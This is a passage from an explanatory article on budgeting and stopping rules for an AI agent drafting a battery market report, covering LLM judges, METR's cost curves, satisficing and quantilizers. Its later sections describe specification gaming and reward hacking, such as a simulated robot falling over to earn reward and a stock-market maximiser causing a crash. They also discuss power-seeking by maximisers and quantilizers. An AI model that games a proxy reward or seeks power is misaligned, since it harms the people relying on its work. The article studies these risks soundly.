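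The manufacturer can reduce the judge's error by paying for more judgments. If the error is all noise, averaging nine independent measurements reduces it from 0.03 to 0.01. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* studies how to divide a budget among judges with different prices and reliabilities, using a method that gives less noisy judges more weight. For example, a judge with twice the error at a tenth of the price provides 2.5 times as much precision per euro. Any bias that differs between the two drafts still limits how small ε can get.

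An error of 0.03 may be too low. Even after Sunkavalli corrected his judges' essay scores, the scores typically differed from the human ones by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for two drafts of the same report probably share much of that error, and the shared part cancels when the manufacturer subtracts one score from the other. The manufacturer can use repeated scores and a few expert comparisons to estimate the remaining error.

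If the report will guide a very large investment, a full point might be worth €500,000 instead of €2,000. A gain of 0.00006 would then cover the cost of a round, but no judge could detect a gain that small. The judge's error would be the only limit, and an hour of a market analyst's time would probably help more than another revision.

### Score against expenditure

The manufacturer can forecast the next gain by plotting the score against the money spent so far. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed metrics based on such curves in a July 2026 note. It writes *s*(*x*) for the score an agent reaches with expenditure *x*, in money, tokens or time.

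The usual way to report a result is the score at one fixed expenditure. METR considers this fine if the curve flattens early, but not if the score keeps rising with more spending. A common alternative is the score at a practical plateau, where the slope falls below some chosen value, but some curves never flatten enough to have one. A third option is to assign values to both score and expenditure, then find the expenditure that best balances the two. METR doesn't recommend any one metric, but the third leads directly to the cost condition in the stopping rule.

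METR notes that many published curves are roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of expenditure adds about the same amount to the score. If each doubling adds *b*, the value of the score minus the cost is highest at

$$x^* = \frac{v\,b}{\ln 2}$$

If a full point is worth €2,000 and each doubling of spending raises the score by 0.05 points, the best amount to spend is about €144. Spending more would still raise the score, but each extra euro would add less than a euro of value.

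The costs should include everything, which for the battery report means the judges' fees and the manufacturer's reading time as well as the agent's computing. METR also points out that the curve can depend on what the agent expects, because someone with a day for a task plans differently from someone with a week. The score after €50 of a €200 run may therefore be lower than the score of an agent that knew it had only €50. METR recommends telling the agent both its budget and how its work will be scored.

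Generating more drafts also helps only up to a point if nobody can pick out the best one. METR quotes earlier research in which results from majority voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples on tasks without an automatic check, even though further samples contained more correct answers.

### The argument for bounded targets

Some researchers argue that, apart from any saving in cost, a limited target is safer than an open-ended one. If they are right, safety is a reason to prefer the pass mark.

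The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He argued that people rarely have the information or the time to find the best option. The standard can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. The manufacturer's stopping rule is similar, but it also requires an estimate of what more searching would gain.

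The safety argument is that a powerful maximiser may find extreme solutions that its designers never considered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Jessica Taylor's work there, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that some failures of a proxy appear only under strong optimisation, so tests with weak optimisation may not reveal them.

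Taylor's proposal is the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses randomly from the top 10%. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so for any harm *C* that can't be negative,

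$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[C]$$

Suppose one battery report in 1,000 has a dangerous fault that also fools the judge into ranking it first. If the agent writes 100 drafts and submits the top-ranked one, it submits a dangerous report 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 drafts, this rises to 63%. If it instead picks at random from the top tenth, the risk is 1% in both cases, but this lowers the expected quality. With an accurate judge and normally distributed quality, the best of 100 drafts is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, while a random pick from the top ten is about 1.7 above.

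Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the system trained to maximise this reward leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations did better than maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, the strictest quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory guaranteed their performance. The guarantee applies when the proxy reward overestimates true quality by an unknown amount. Carey shows that if the proxy underestimates quality, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the better guarantee.

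The protection also depends on the ordinary actions being fairly safe, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If 5% of an agent's ordinary drafts contain an invented source, up to half of the top tenth could contain one. Common faults therefore still need a hard minimum, because quantilizing protects against rare ones. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A revision loop has a similar problem, because the tenfold factor can compound with each choice. After five rounds with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of choices could be up to 100,000 times as likely as under ordinary drafting.

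A bounded target doesn't guarantee moderate methods either. A satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is one way to reach a threshold. Taylor argues that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such delegation is rare among ordinary actions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it analyses, so choosing less than the maximum may not remove the tendency to seek power.

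The main practical objection to limiting optimisation is that it reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation limits an agent's planning and execution in general, and is unlikely to justify that loss as a safety measure. It describes limiting how far ahead an agent optimises as more promising, citing experiments in which this prevented multi-step reward hacking. Research on less-than-maximal goals has continued, for example in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024).

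For a battery report, the performance objection seems stronger than the safety argument about extreme solutions, because someone reads the report before acting on it, and the budget and stopping rule already limit how hard the agent optimises. The safety argument is stronger if the agent can act on its own conclusions, for instance by signing contracts with German suppliers.

### When to use only a pass mark

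A plain pass mark is enough for some tasks. If the expected gain from even one revision is below the stopping threshold, the best plan is to accept the first draft that meets the minimums. Suppose a full point on the quality of an internal meeting summary is worth €10 and another round costs €1. A revision would have to improve the score by more than 0.10 to be worthwhile. If the manufacturer doesn't expect that much improvement, it should just check that the summary lists the decisions correctly. A pass mark is also better when the judge can't reliably distinguish acceptable work from excellent work, since a graded score would then reward noise and bias.

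A pass mark is also the safer choice when the agent's actions are hard to reverse and an open-ended goal could lead it to go too far. An agent with access to the manufacturer's accounts should be asked to pay this month's approved invoices, not to reduce costs as much as possible. The pass mark should cover the method as well as the result, for example by requiring the agent to pay only the listed suppliers.

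Finally, some work has to be right every time. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. If the agent files customs forms for every battery shipment, the manufacturer should count how many forms pass and work on the failures.
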